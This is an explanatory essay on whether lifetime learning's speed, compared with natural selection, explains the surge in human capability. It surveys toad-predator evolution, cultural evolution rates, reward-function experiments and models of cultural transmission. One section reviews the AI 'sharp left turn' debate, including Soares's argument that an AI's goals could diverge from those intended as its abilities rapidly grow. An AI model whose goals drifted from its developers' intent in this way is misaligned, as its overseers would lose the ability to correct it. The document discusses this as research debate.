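# Speed of lifetime learning compared with natural selection as an explanation of human capability

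## The claim that learning outran natural selection by being faster

Natural selection and learning both fit animals to their environment, but at very different speeds. Selection shifts the mix of gene variants in a population a little each generation, because animals with some variants leave more offspring than animals with others. Learning changes the connections in a single brain throughout an animal's life, in response to what happens to it. A human generation takes two or three decades, while a person can learn not to touch a hot stove in a second. One explanation of human capability is that natural selection eventually produced a process much faster than itself, which allowed humans to surpass everything selection had produced before.

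Writers on artificial intelligence have used this explanation the most. Training an AI model is also a slow process that can produce a faster one, and if speed explains human capability, something similar might happen during a training run.

### Two loops and one poisonous toad

The cane toad was brought to Queensland in 1935 to control sugar cane pests and has since spread across Australia. It is poisonous at every stage of life, and many of the predators that tried to eat it died. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, review how predators evolved in response. Black snakes now inherit a reluctance to attack toads and a resistance to their poison. Many toad-eating snakes have evolved heads too small to swallow a toad large enough to kill them. Selection produced these changes because the snakes that swallowed big toads died and the others left the offspring.

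In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) describe laying 2,395 baits for wild freshwater crocodiles in four gorge systems of north-western Australia. Each bait was a toad carcass with its poison removed and a nausea-inducing chemical added. The crocodiles soon refused the toad baits but kept eating chicken. Their behaviour changed without any change in their genes. People learn in the same way when they avoid a food that once made them ill.

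In this example, selection is the *outer loop*, the slower process that shapes a learner, and the crocodile's learning is the *inner loop*, the faster process that runs inside that learner. An *update* is one change made by either loop, such as a generation's shift in gene frequencies or a change in one brain after a bad meal. The *speed gap* is the number of inner-loop updates for each outer-loop update. If an animal makes L learning updates a year and a generation lasts T years, the gap is L × T. For a crocodile that learns something from a hundred meals a year, with a generation of fifteen years, the gap is 1,500. The figure depends heavily on what one counts as an update. It passes a billion if one counts changes in the brain, as the AI researcher Quintin Pope has done for humans.

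Natural selection also affects how well animals learn. Caller and Brown compared rainbowfish from Queensland waters where toads had lived for about sixty years with rainbowfish from a river that toads had not reached. They offered both groups red and green food pellets, one colour soaked in bitter quinine, in ten trials a day for five days. Attacks on the bitter pellets declined significantly among the fish from toad country, while the decline among the other fish was not statistically significant. Caller and Brown conclude that generations of selection among toxic prey had produced better learners. The experiment used only a dozen fish from each population. All of them came from the wild, so their earlier diets may account for part of the difference.

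A *capability surge* is a rise in what a lineage or system can do that is far faster than its earlier trend. It is a much larger change than a crocodile learning to refuse toads, which leaves the animal otherwise the same. The human lineage carried food by hand for millions of years, then began shipping it across oceans within a few thousand years. The speed explanation tries to explain this surge.

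### How the claim entered the AI debate

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that humans can solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection", and used the comparison to suggest how abruptly machines might leave humans behind. He granted that other animals also adapt and invent, but often no faster than selection, because they have to try things out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and Vinge attributed their speed to this ability rather than to merely having a brain.

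In the same essay, Vinge doubts that speed would achieve much without the right kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight, and suggests that rewiring the mind first might change the result. He calls a faster human-like mind "weak superhumanity" and expects the profound changes to come from better kinds of minds.

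Fifteen years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took up the comparison in a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve. Two of his pieces from the exchange, later collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, concern speed. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats selection and intelligence as two kinds of search, each able to find a small target in an enormous space of possible designs. Yudkowsky argues that selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

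Yudkowsky's essay attributes human capability to more than the speed of learning. Cats learn too, he points out, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. In his account, brains before humans lacked natural selection's generality, which lets it produce a wide range of designs, and its ability to accumulate results. Humans pulled ahead when they acquired both, using language and writing to pass on skills.

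Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) makes the case more playfully, and devotes more of its argument to speed alone than any other work in this literature. Two observers, who have watched the universe from the start without ever seeing an intelligence, argue about what the new "humans" might achieve. Skeptic supposes that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection. Believer suggests three orders of magnitude, with whole complex machines designed in centuries. Skeptic protests that a day is nothing, since a single millennium has 365,242 of them. Believer replies that a brain needs about a second to see a fly, aim and catch it, and that a day has 86,400 seconds.

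The dialogue soon revises the claim that learning outran natural selection by being faster. Skeptic demands one factor that would make brains so quick, and Believer's answer is abstraction. A brain that has tried a few designs can infer something about designs it has never tried, and so skips most of the search, while selection has to test each variant in living animals. Much of the speed that impresses Believer therefore comes from needing fewer trials to reach good designs. A brain that ran its trials faster but learned no more from each would be less capable than one that could abstract.

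Skeptic has two better objections. Animal brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort. And chimpanzees share, by Skeptic's figure, 95% of their genome with humans, so they ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer answers that optimization will accumulate in the ideas, and that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. When Skeptic asks why so small a difference in brains should matter so much, Believer has only candidate explanations, none of which is a difference in how fast the brain changes: learning that compounds during childhood, slightly better abstraction that allows much faster search, a feedback loop in a brain able to control itself, or a threshold at which one missing part makes the difference between walking and flying. Believer adds that these may all multiply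 together.

One reader added a simpler reason for the chimpanzees' absence. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so an improvement in the human brain could spread only as humans spread, whereas inventions pass between human groups through imitation and talk. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that the analogy as a whole was superficial and proved nothing. Its main purpose was to counter the habit of dismissing a future because it sounds absurd.

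The argument took its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem*, in which Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system begins to work well in fields far beyond anything in its training. Soares used the Moon landing as support, since humans reached the Moon with brains that had evolved for other work, without generations of selection for skill at rocketry. Soares adds that the curves for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, which animals had pushed upward for ages, bend sharply when humans arrive.

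Soares's argument depends on speed only in a limited way. It requires natural selection to be too slow to have adapted anyone for rocketry, which is easy to grant, but it does not require learning to be fast. The argument would still hold if getting from the first stone tools to the Moon had taken ten times as long, with no selection for engineering talent along the way. It rests on generality because, on his view, many different problems teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a mind that learns those lessons can use them anywhere. Soares also sets aside the idea that the turn requires an AI to rewrite itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

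The second half of the argument concerns motives. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, but those descendants invented condoms once they were intelligent enough to understand this. Soares expects an AI's intended goals to fail in the same way, just as its abilities begin to grow rapidly. He lists the usual replies, that selection is an unintelligent optimizer, that humans were not so far above the trend, and that culture produced human capability and cannot do so again, but declines to argue with them.

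In 2023 Pope, an opponent of the evolutionary analogy, put speed at the centre when summarising the argument for it. Pope's summary was roughly that evolution, the outer process, built a much faster inner process, whose gains far outstripped anything evolution had put into humans directly, and that training will likewise create something inside an AI that gains abilities faster than training can insert them. This is close to the pure speed claim, and puts more weight on speed than Soares's own text does. Pope accepts that learning is much faster than evolution and that human capability surged, but credits the surge to people passing on what they learn.

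Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews the dispute and finds Pope's account incomplete too. Byrnes argues that progress without limit needs three ingredients: a way to generate and transmit new ideas, a way to select the ones that work or make sense, and a way for the selected ideas to accumulate so that later ideas build on them. Byrnes says Pope discusses only the first. Speed is not on the list, since natural selection has all three ingredients and is slow. Byrnes does think humans have changed their own surroundings faster than any other species, but that speed results from the three ingredients working together.

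More recently, the evolutionary argument has moved away from speed. Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarizes the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, they use evolution to show how hard it is to predict what a mind will want: nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or sex with contraception from the pressures that shaped human beings.

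### Three readings of the claim

Nearly every version of the claim mentions speed, though none of these writers holds that speed alone is enough to make a learner surge. Speed could play quite different roles in the explanation, and the differences are easiest to see if we call the speed gap G and the size of the surge S.

On the *speed-alone* reading, S depends on G and nothing else important, so a sufficiently fast learner inside a slow process will outpace that process.

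On the *trigger* reading, something other than speed starts the surge, and speed determines its size. The trigger could be language or some way of passing on what one has learned. In symbols, S = t × f(G), where t is 0 before the trigger and 1 afterwards, and f increases with the gap G. Before the trigger, even a gap of a billion produces no surge.

On the *conditions* reading, speed is one of several requirements, and S behaves like the minimum of them: how fast individuals learn, how much of their learning they pass on, and how well they tell good ideas from bad. Byrnes's three ingredients fit this reading most naturally. Extra speed helps only while speed is the limiting factor. Beyond that point the surge stops growing with the gap, whereas on the trigger reading it would keep growing.

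Each reading has different implications for animals. If speed alone is enough, surges should be common, since many species learn within a lifetime. They should also be more common in long-lived animals, because the gap is learning rate multiplied by generation length. At the same rate of learning, an animal with a twenty-year generation has twenty times the gap of one that breeds every year. The trigger reading allows for many fast learners that never surge, as long as they all lack the trigger. An animal that had both the trigger and a wide gap but never surged would count against it. The conditions reading predicts such animals, along with others that learn fast, pass on a little of what they learn, and gain a little from doing so.

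The date of the human surge is a second test. If speed alone explains the surge, it should have started around the time learning became much faster than natural selection. As Skeptic objected, that was hundreds of millions of years ago if ordinary animal learning is already fast enough. Vinge could answer that the relevant gap opened only when humans began to simulate the world in their heads, but then the date depends on when that ability appeared, and speed is no longer the whole explanation. If a trigger started the surge, the record should show a sharp change at that point, with no change in how fast individual brains learn. If several conditions had to be met, the surge began when the last of them was met. It may also have come in stages, with long periods of little change while something it needed was in short supply.

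In AI, the outer loop is the training of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which are updated at each *optimizer step*. The usual candidate for an inner loop is *in-context learning*, a model's improvement from what it has read or tried in its current input while its weights stay fixed. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a handful of examples in the input can teach a model a new notation or writing style, but the model loses everything it learned this way when the conversation ends. On the speed-alone reading, that loss doesn't matter, and a surge in capability should come once models do enough in-context learning per optimizer step. Longer inputs and longer working sessions would therefore bring the surge nearer.

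On the trigger reading, the loss is decisive if the trigger is *retention*, meaning that learned results are passed on so that later learners start from them. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* separates systems that accumulate information only within a session from systems that write it to an external store and read it back later. If retention is the trigger, we would expect a jump when systems move from the first kind to the second, or to lasting changes in the weights, and the speed gap at that point would indicate the jump's likely size.

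If speed is only one condition, a store of saved conclusions may do little by itself. A model that cannot tell its sound conclusions from the rest will save many unsound ones, and faster learning will fill the store with them sooner. If several conditions are needed, abilities would rise as the shortage of each one eased. Byrnes expects AI systems to acquire all three ingredients eventually, possibly through a new training method, and would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run.

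## How large the speed gap is and what makes fast learning possible

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope estimates that a brain makes about a billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one, which is a generation. The estimate uses what Pope calls conservative assumptions: a brain makes two updates a second, and a generation lasts twenty years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.26 billion updates per generation.

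Assuming a generation of thirty years instead of twenty would raise the gap by only half. The update rate matters much more, and Pope offers no evidence for two updates a second. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that suggests a ceiling on the rate. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. If every step also changed the brain's connections, the gap would be 63 billion. If we count only things a person could later report having learned, and assume ten a day, the gap is 73,000.

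### One brain against a whole population

A brain update and a generation of selection are very different events. Burning a finger changes connections in only one brain, whereas the whole snake population changes when cane toads kill the least cautious snakes of a generation. Pope thinks that comparing the number of updates, if anything, favors selection, because a brain update is "probably better" at accumulating information than a generation of selection. Pope gives no measurement to support this, yet goes on to credit learning with billions of times more optimization power than evolution. That claim follows from the number of updates only if both kinds of update contribute about the same amount.

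In a population of 10,000, selection tests 10,000 combinations of genes each generation. But each of those animals also has a brain that learns, so there are still 1.26 billion brain updates for each life that selection tests. Comparing a single brain with the whole population lowers the ratio to 126,000, or to 1,260 in a population of a million, but this leaves out the learning in all the other brains.

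But selection can combine useful variants that arose in different animals, because their descendants can inherit them together. What each animal learns stays with that animal unless others copy it, and ten thousand brains learning separately mostly learn the same things, such as where the water is.

Yudkowsky's essay offers a better measure, "serial causal depth", which is the length of a chain of events that happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, however many inventors were available. A population of any size gets one step deeper per generation. Yudkowsky estimates that a person's line of descent since the rise of complex animals, over half a billion years ago, is between a hundred million and a hundred billion generations deep. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one remark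 every five seconds, their conversation would be about a trillion remarks deep. That is 126 million remarks per twenty-year generation, a tenth of Pope's figure.

Pope's figure of a billion is therefore a reasonable upper limit on depth, the number of changes that could build on one another in one brain during one generation. It is an upper limit because most updates don't build on the one before.

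### Measured rates of change

We can also compare what the two processes produce. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared how fast the dimensions of human artefacts and animals' bodies change. He took 573 rates of change for artefacts from the archaeological literature, covering measurements such as the length of spear and arrow points, the thickness of pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of farmhouses. He took another 503 rates for living and fossil animals from existing collections, leaving out animals in laboratories or in places that people had disturbed.

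Perreault expressed every rate in darwins. If a dimension goes from x₁ to x₂ over Δt million years, its rate in darwins is

rate = ln(x₂ / x₁) / Δt

and he ignored whether the change was growth or shrinkage. A pot wall that thickens from 6 to 6.6 millimetres in a century changes at about 950 darwins. Because of the logarithm, a 10% change counts the same in a beak as in a longhouse.

The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, a ratio of about 1.5. These averages are hard to interpret because measurements over short intervals give higher rates than measurements over long ones. A finch's beak may grow for a few years and then shrink again, so measurements a few years apart can show rapid change while measurements a century apart show almost none. Dimensions also tend to stay within workable limits over time. Perreault found the same pattern in artefacts. Archaeologists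 can date recent objects at shorter intervals, which partly explains why culture seems to have sped up recently.

To correct for this, he fitted a line for each group relating the logarithm of the rate to the logarithm of the interval, then compared the lines at equal intervals. Over one year, the typical rate was 21,989 darwins for artefacts and 14,707 for animals, again a ratio of 1.5. Over a thousand years, the rates were 348.5 and 60.9, a ratio of 5.7. The ratio grows roughly as the fifth root of the interval. At the thousand-year rates, an artefact's dimensions typically change by about 42% in a thousand years and an animal's by about 6%.

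These are rates per unit of time, and many of the animals breed far more often than people do. Perreault therefore repeated the comparison per generation, counting a human generation as twenty years and dropping the fossils because he had no good generation times for them. His fitted coefficients imply that artefacts change about 35 times as much per generation as animals do over an interval of one year, and about 42 times as much over a thousand years.

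In 2020 Lambert, Leroi and colleagues found no clear speed advantage for modern culture. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that they studied 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a British medical journal. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels over roughly half a century in each case, and compared the rates of change with those of animals such as Darwin's finches, moths and a snail, which biologists had studied in the hope of watching them evolve. The cultural traits and the animals changed at about the same pace. Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist on the team, suggests that audiences like what they already know. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts, so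 a lot of change from year to year produces little net change over fifty years.

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals in this study produce a new generation about once a year. He thinks culture should be compared with the evolution of a species that breeds as slowly as humans. Leroi replied that a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, which also take about a year to appear. But he agreed that even the slowest cultural traits in the study change faster than human biology, and admitted that the team had no data on computers or mobile phones, which would almost certainly have shown very fast change. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Perreault found that culture changes only 50% faster than biology over one year, and Lambert and colleagues compared culture with some of the fastest-evolving animals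 on record.

### Why the measured ratios are so small

None of these ratios is close to a billion. Pope expects culture to advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even after allowing for how little each generation passes on. That is more than two thousand times the ratio that Perreault's figures imply.

Some of the difference comes from the measurements. Perreault recorded dimensions, so a switch from spears to bows would not appear in his data, however much it changed hunting. He also warns that when artefacts change very quickly, archaeologists may be unable to tell whether the same people made them, so the fastest changes drop out of the record. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reports that biologists often struggle to separate genetic change from the direct effects of an animal's surroundings on its body. If some of the fast change in animals is not genetic,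 selection is slower than Perreault's figures suggest, and the true ratio is larger.

These problems could hide a factor of ten or a hundred, but probably not a factor of many millions. Most of the larger factor comes from how brains use their updates. A brain uses most of them for things like following a conversation or keeping the body upright, and very few for the shape of an arrowhead. Updates also cancel one another. A series of 1.26 billion equal steps in random directions along a line would typically end only about 35,000 steps from the start, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Children also spend years learning what their parents already know, which takes hundreds of millions of updates and adds nothing to the stock of techniques.

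Individual brains also contribute little to any one tool. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools that typically no one person could invent. Populations develop these tools, usually over many generations. People also often resist changing them. Perreault cites Japanese swordsmiths, who followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and notes that communities may punish people who break their norms. So a brain can change a billion times in a generation while the tools its owner makes change only about forty times as much as an animal's body does.

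### Faster steps and better steps

How much learning or natural selection achieves depends on how many updates it makes and how much each one helps. If learning makes n updates in a generation, and each improves the animal's behaviour by v on average, the total improvement is n × v. The speed gap between the two processes measures only the difference in n.

Testing a new gene variant by natural selection takes an animal's whole life and yields one result, the number of its offspring. Because that number depends on all of the animal's genes together and on a good deal of luck, selection can favour a useful variant only through its average effect across many lives.

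A brain can often link an action to its result more easily than natural selection can, because the result tends to follow soon after. Someone who touches a hot stove knows which movement caused the pain. Some brains can also evaluate an action without performing it. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees*, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they test their options. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an option internally and reject it.

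If only one of a river's twenty fords is shallow enough to cross, a Skinnerian creature will try about ten before it finds the right one, while a Popperian creature that can judge depth from the look of the water will try one. If each attempt takes an hour, the Popperian creature gets across about ten times sooner, even though its brain may update no faster.

Imagining a river crossing takes less time than wading in, so one could call this speed too. But it helps only if the animal's model of rivers is good enough that the imagined river behaves like the real one. When Vinge and Yudkowsky call brains faster than natural selection, they partly mean that brains get more from each trial, so it is hard to read their claim as being about speed alone. Two species could have the same speed gap and gain very different amounts from it, and the quality of their models would then explain more than the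 gap does.

Pope's guess about how much a brain update achieves compared with a generation of selection seems right for the update from burning a finger, but doubtful for the average half-second of life. A generation of selection may spread heritable resistance to toad poison a little further among Queensland's black snakes, which is more than most half-seconds of experience achieve.

Frequent updates help a brain especially little when it has to wait for results. Yudkowsky points out that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time, whereas in mathematics thinking speed is almost the only limit. He also observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that thinking limits their research more than instruments do. Animals have to wait too. A bird gets information about which berries are safe only when it eats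 some, however fast its brain changes.

### Feedback that arrives in time

Natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, and that result comes far too late for the animal to learn from. A crocodile that eats a poisonous toad may die before it can learn to avoid them. The Australian crocodiles could learn to refuse toads because the baits only made them ill. Their nausea was a *proxy signal*, quick feedback that guides learning in place of reproductive success. Pain, taste and curiosity are proxy signals too. Pope notes that nothing in the human brain's own training refers to genetic fitness, and that evolution does not intervene when someone is learning the wrong thing.

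Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat these signals as something that selection can improve. Their simulated animals, or agents, use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A reward function r, which assigns a number to each situation, stays fixed for the agent's whole life. A separate fitness function F scores the life as a whole. If h is the full history of a life under r, the best reward function is

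r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

where the average runs over many possible environments. The outer loop looks for r*, and the inner loop learns to get whatever r rewards. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F.

The learning rule gives less weight to rewards that come later. For each situation and action, an agent keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus 0.99 times its best estimate for the new situation. A reward k steps in the future therefore counts for 0.99 to the power k of its full value, which is 37% at a hundred steps and about 0.004% at a thousand. If the only reward came at the end of a life of 75,000 steps, it would have almost no influence on what the agent did when young, even if the agent could live the same life again.

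In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with walls that divided it into four connected rooms. Food stayed in one corner and water in another throughout each life, but the corners differed from life to life. Only eating added to the agent's fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. Some rewarded only what counted towards fitness, and every function that outperformed the best of these included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size. If it was too large, the agents kept drinking when they should have been eating.

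Another experiment put the food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which would have looked like play, and began eating at an almost steady rate as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward reflected only fitness had to start learning once the food appeared.

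Animals have signals of this kind. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite observations of hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and of monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window. The appeal of exploring more likely comes from evolution than from experience. One influential theory held that animals come to enjoy exploring because it has led them to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to make that connection, and exploring keeps its appeal without leading to food again.

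In an experiment from the same paper, an agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it cannot see until it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. After each step of its 10,000-step life, the agent updates its model of the world and works out the best plan according to that model. When Singh and colleagues rewarded it only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms. With no reward, it moved at random and ate 60.5. With a small reward for eating and a large one for doing things it had not done recently, it ate 408.7.

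All of these agents updated their models 10,000 times in a life, so the speed gap was the same, yet the most successful ate over 370 times as many worms as the least successful. The agent rewarded only for eating was a Popperian creature, which planned using its model, but it did worse than one that acted at random because the model was wrong. It had no memory of which corridors it had already checked, so it kept expecting food where it had once found some, and got stuck.

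The agents' worlds are tiny and were designed to illustrate the effect, so these results give little reason to expect a factor of 370 in nature. But the experiments also make learning easier for the agents without proxies than it would be in nature, because fitness here consists of eating. Even agents rewarded only for fitness get feedback the moment they eat, whereas an animal that cared only about descendants could wait years for it. Singh and colleagues found their agents' rewards by searching through thousands of candidates, whereas the agents in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) inherit theirs from their parents.

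### Whether a learner could be fast without proxies

A fast learner might not need proxy signals if it understood enough. Singh and colleagues quote an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best to care only about the expected number of its descendants. Such an agent would not need hunger, because it would already know that starving would leave it with fewer descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that any agent that understands less gains an evolutionary advantage by valuing things like food and sex for their own sake.

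Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found a similar pattern in the corridors. They let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. With eight steps or more, it could always plan a route to the worm and needed only a reward for eating. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped greatly, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

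They also tested agents that could not see the worm from a distance. One that kept track of where it had looked ate 0.115 worms per step. A forgetful agent ate almost nothing when rewarded only for eating, but 0.075 worms per step with the best proxy reward, which made up for much of its weakness. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* identifies three conditions under which searching for better rewards should be particularly useful, and most animals face all three: varied environments, changing environments and short lifetimes.

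An animal that aimed directly at having descendants would still need to understand the world. If selection built in that understanding, then selection produced what the speed explanation credits to learning. If the animal learned it, it needed other quick feedback, such as the difference between what it expected to see and what it saw. Pope counts these prediction errors, along with rewards, as part of what trains a human brain. Prediction errors are probably the only feedback frequent enough to make two updates a second useful, but they are proxy signals too, since they can improve an animal's model of the world without any information about its offspring.

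Speed therefore cannot explain capability without proxies, because a brain that changes quickly without feedback only drifts. This is compatible with the trigger and conditions readings if good proxies count among the things a fast learner needs. But proxies alone do little to explain why human capability surged, since rats and monkeys also have hunger, pain and curiosity.

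## What speed achieves when learning dies with the learner and when it is passed on

Good proxy signals let an animal learn a great deal in its lifetime. Suppose it learns 1,000 useful things, such as where to find water in a drought, but passes none of them on before it dies. Its offspring learn 1,000 things of their own, many of them the same ones, and so does each generation after them. After a hundred generations, the animals know no more than the first generation did.

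If they learned twice as fast, every generation would reach 2,000, but knowledge would then stay level again. Only natural selection can produce a lasting trend. If selection makes each generation 0.1% better at learning, what an animal knows at the end of its life rises by 0.1% a generation, whether it knows a thousand things or a billion. A wide speed gap can make one species far more capable than another, but while all learning dies with the learner, it cannot keep a lineage's capability rising faster than selection improves its brains.

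### A store that leaks

Retention changes this. Let K be the amount of knowledge a generation inherits, L the amount it learns for itself, e the share of L that it adds to the common store, and d the share of the store that disappears each generation. Then

K(next) = (1 − d)K + eL

The store stops growing when it loses as much as it gains, which happens at K = eL/d, where L is the number of things each generation learns, e is the fraction of them it stores, and d is the fraction of the store lost each generation. If each generation learns 1,000 things and stores 1% of them, it adds ten, and the store stops growing at 10/d things.

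| Share of the store lost each generation | Store if L = 1,000 | Store if L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | levels off at 20 | levels off at 40 |
| d = 0.01 | levels off at 1,000 | levels off at 2,000 |
| d = 0 | grows by 10 a generation | grows by 20 a generation |

If half the store of knowledge is lost each generation, inheritance adds only 2% to what animals would know without it. If 1% is lost, inheritance eventually doubles what they know, but the store takes 69 generations to get halfway to its final size, or nearly 1,400 years if a generation lasts twenty years.

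Doubling L doubles every figure in the table, but it doesn't remove a ceiling or make the store reach it any sooner. Better retention can do far more, since cutting d from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the ceiling fiftyfold. Animals that still lost half their store would have to learn fifty times faster to reach the same ceiling.

Even with no loss, the store grows by the same amount each generation, so its percentage growth falls. Adding ten items enlarges a store of 100 by 10% but a store of 10,000 by only 0.1%. For growth to accelerate, L has to rise with K, as it does when people who inherit arithmetic discover things that people without it could not. Suppose each stored item lets a generation learn b extra things, so that L = 1,000 + bK. If eb is greater than d, the store then grows without limit, and by more each generation. With e and d both at 0.01, b has to exceed 1.

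In this version, speed can determine whether the store keeps growing. If b is 0.8, the store levels off at 5,000. If the same animals learn everything twice as fast, L becomes 2,000 + 1.6K, and the store keeps growing, eventually by about 0.6% a generation. But this works only because the animals already retain nearly enough of their store. Animals that lost half their store each generation would need b to be above 50 for it to keep growing.

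In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) model the exponential growth that historical records show in the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries. They conclude that passing culture on cannot produce such growth by itself, and that existing culture must also make people more creative.

They also suggest an earlier role for individual learning. Natural selection cannot favour an ability to copy others when the others know nothing worth copying, so copying seems unable to start. They propose that individuals may have become more creative first, which gave copiers something to copy. In the store model, a large L would have come before a large e, and fast learning would have helped to create the retention that later made it so productive. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) offers some support. In its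 model, inaccurate copying can evolve even where individual learning is infrequent and carries a fitness penalty. If accurate copying needs stricter conditions, that could explain why many species learn from one another but few build on what they learn.

The store model leaves out the time and effort needed to learn what is inherited. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argues that as a culture grows, each new generation needs more time and effort to acquire it, which may limit how large it can get. Suppose a lifetime has room for 1,000 items, inherited or new, so that a generation inheriting K can discover only 1,000 − K. The store then cannot exceed 1,000 even if nothing is lost, and at d = 0.01 it levels off at 500. Faster learners raise both limits because they have more time for discovery after learning the old material. People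 also get round the limit by specialising, so that nobody has to learn everything.

### How accurately learners have to copy

The size of d depends on how animals learn from each other. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, worked out when a skill such as fishing for termites can persist by social learning. If each youngster tries to learn it from one randomly chosen adult, and succeeds with probability c when the adult has the skill, the share of the population with the skill after t generations is

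x(t) = x(0) × c^t

When c is 0.9, a skill that everyone has at first falls to 35% of the population after ten generations and below 1% after 44. If each youngster has only one adult to learn from, faster learning or extra attempts slow the decline but cannot stop it, because some adults lack the skill and cannot teach it however long the youngster watches.

Enquist and colleagues checked two ways in which a population might make up for this. First, the skill might help animals that have it live longer, leaving more of them to copy. At c = 0.9, it would have to lengthen their lives by more than 11% to persist at all, and by 111% for nine in ten animals to have it. Biologists very rarely find effects that large. Second, youngsters who fail to copy the skill might discover it alone. To keep it in 90% of the population, 47% of those youngsters would have to succeed, and animals would hardly need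 culture to acquire a skill that easy to discover.

Having several teachers works much better. If a youngster makes n attempts, each with a different adult, the share with the skill changes from x to

x(next) = 1 − (1 − cx)^n

and the skill can last whenever cn is greater than 1. With two teachers, copying has to succeed more than half the time. With ten, a success rate of 23% is enough to keep the skill in 90% of the population. While a skill is rare, each animal that has it passes it to about cn others, so the condition is the same as for an epidemic, in which each patient has to infect more than one other person.

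In the model, a small difference between species in copying accuracy could also have large effects, because a slight improvement near the threshold turns short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones. Birdsong is among the most accurately copied animal traits, but 15–25% of it changes each generation, even though young birds hear several tutors many times. Humans may sometimes copy almost perfectly through long apprenticeships, such as a sushi chef's.

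If a skill lasts long enough, animals have a chance to improve it. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated groups that started with two of ten basic traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event, a group invented another basic trait, combined two existing traits, modified one, or lost one. Traits differed in usefulness, and groups tended to lose the less useful ones first. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four kinds of event and combined the number, complexity and usefulness of the resulting traits into a single score.

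The probability of loss accounted for 75% of the variation in this score, the probability of combination for 30%, and the probability of invention for almost none. These shares overlap because the four probabilities had to add up to one. When loss made up more than half of all events, groups sometimes had no culture at all. At half they had a little, at 40% they had much more, and below that almost every group built up a complex culture.

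Part of this result follows from the set-up. Each successful event adds or removes one trait, so a group can accumulate traits only if fewer than half of these events are losses. The threshold therefore depends on loss relative to creation, and animals that learned faster could cross it by creating more traits while losing the same number. To address this objection, Lewis and Laland ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss was still the most important factor.

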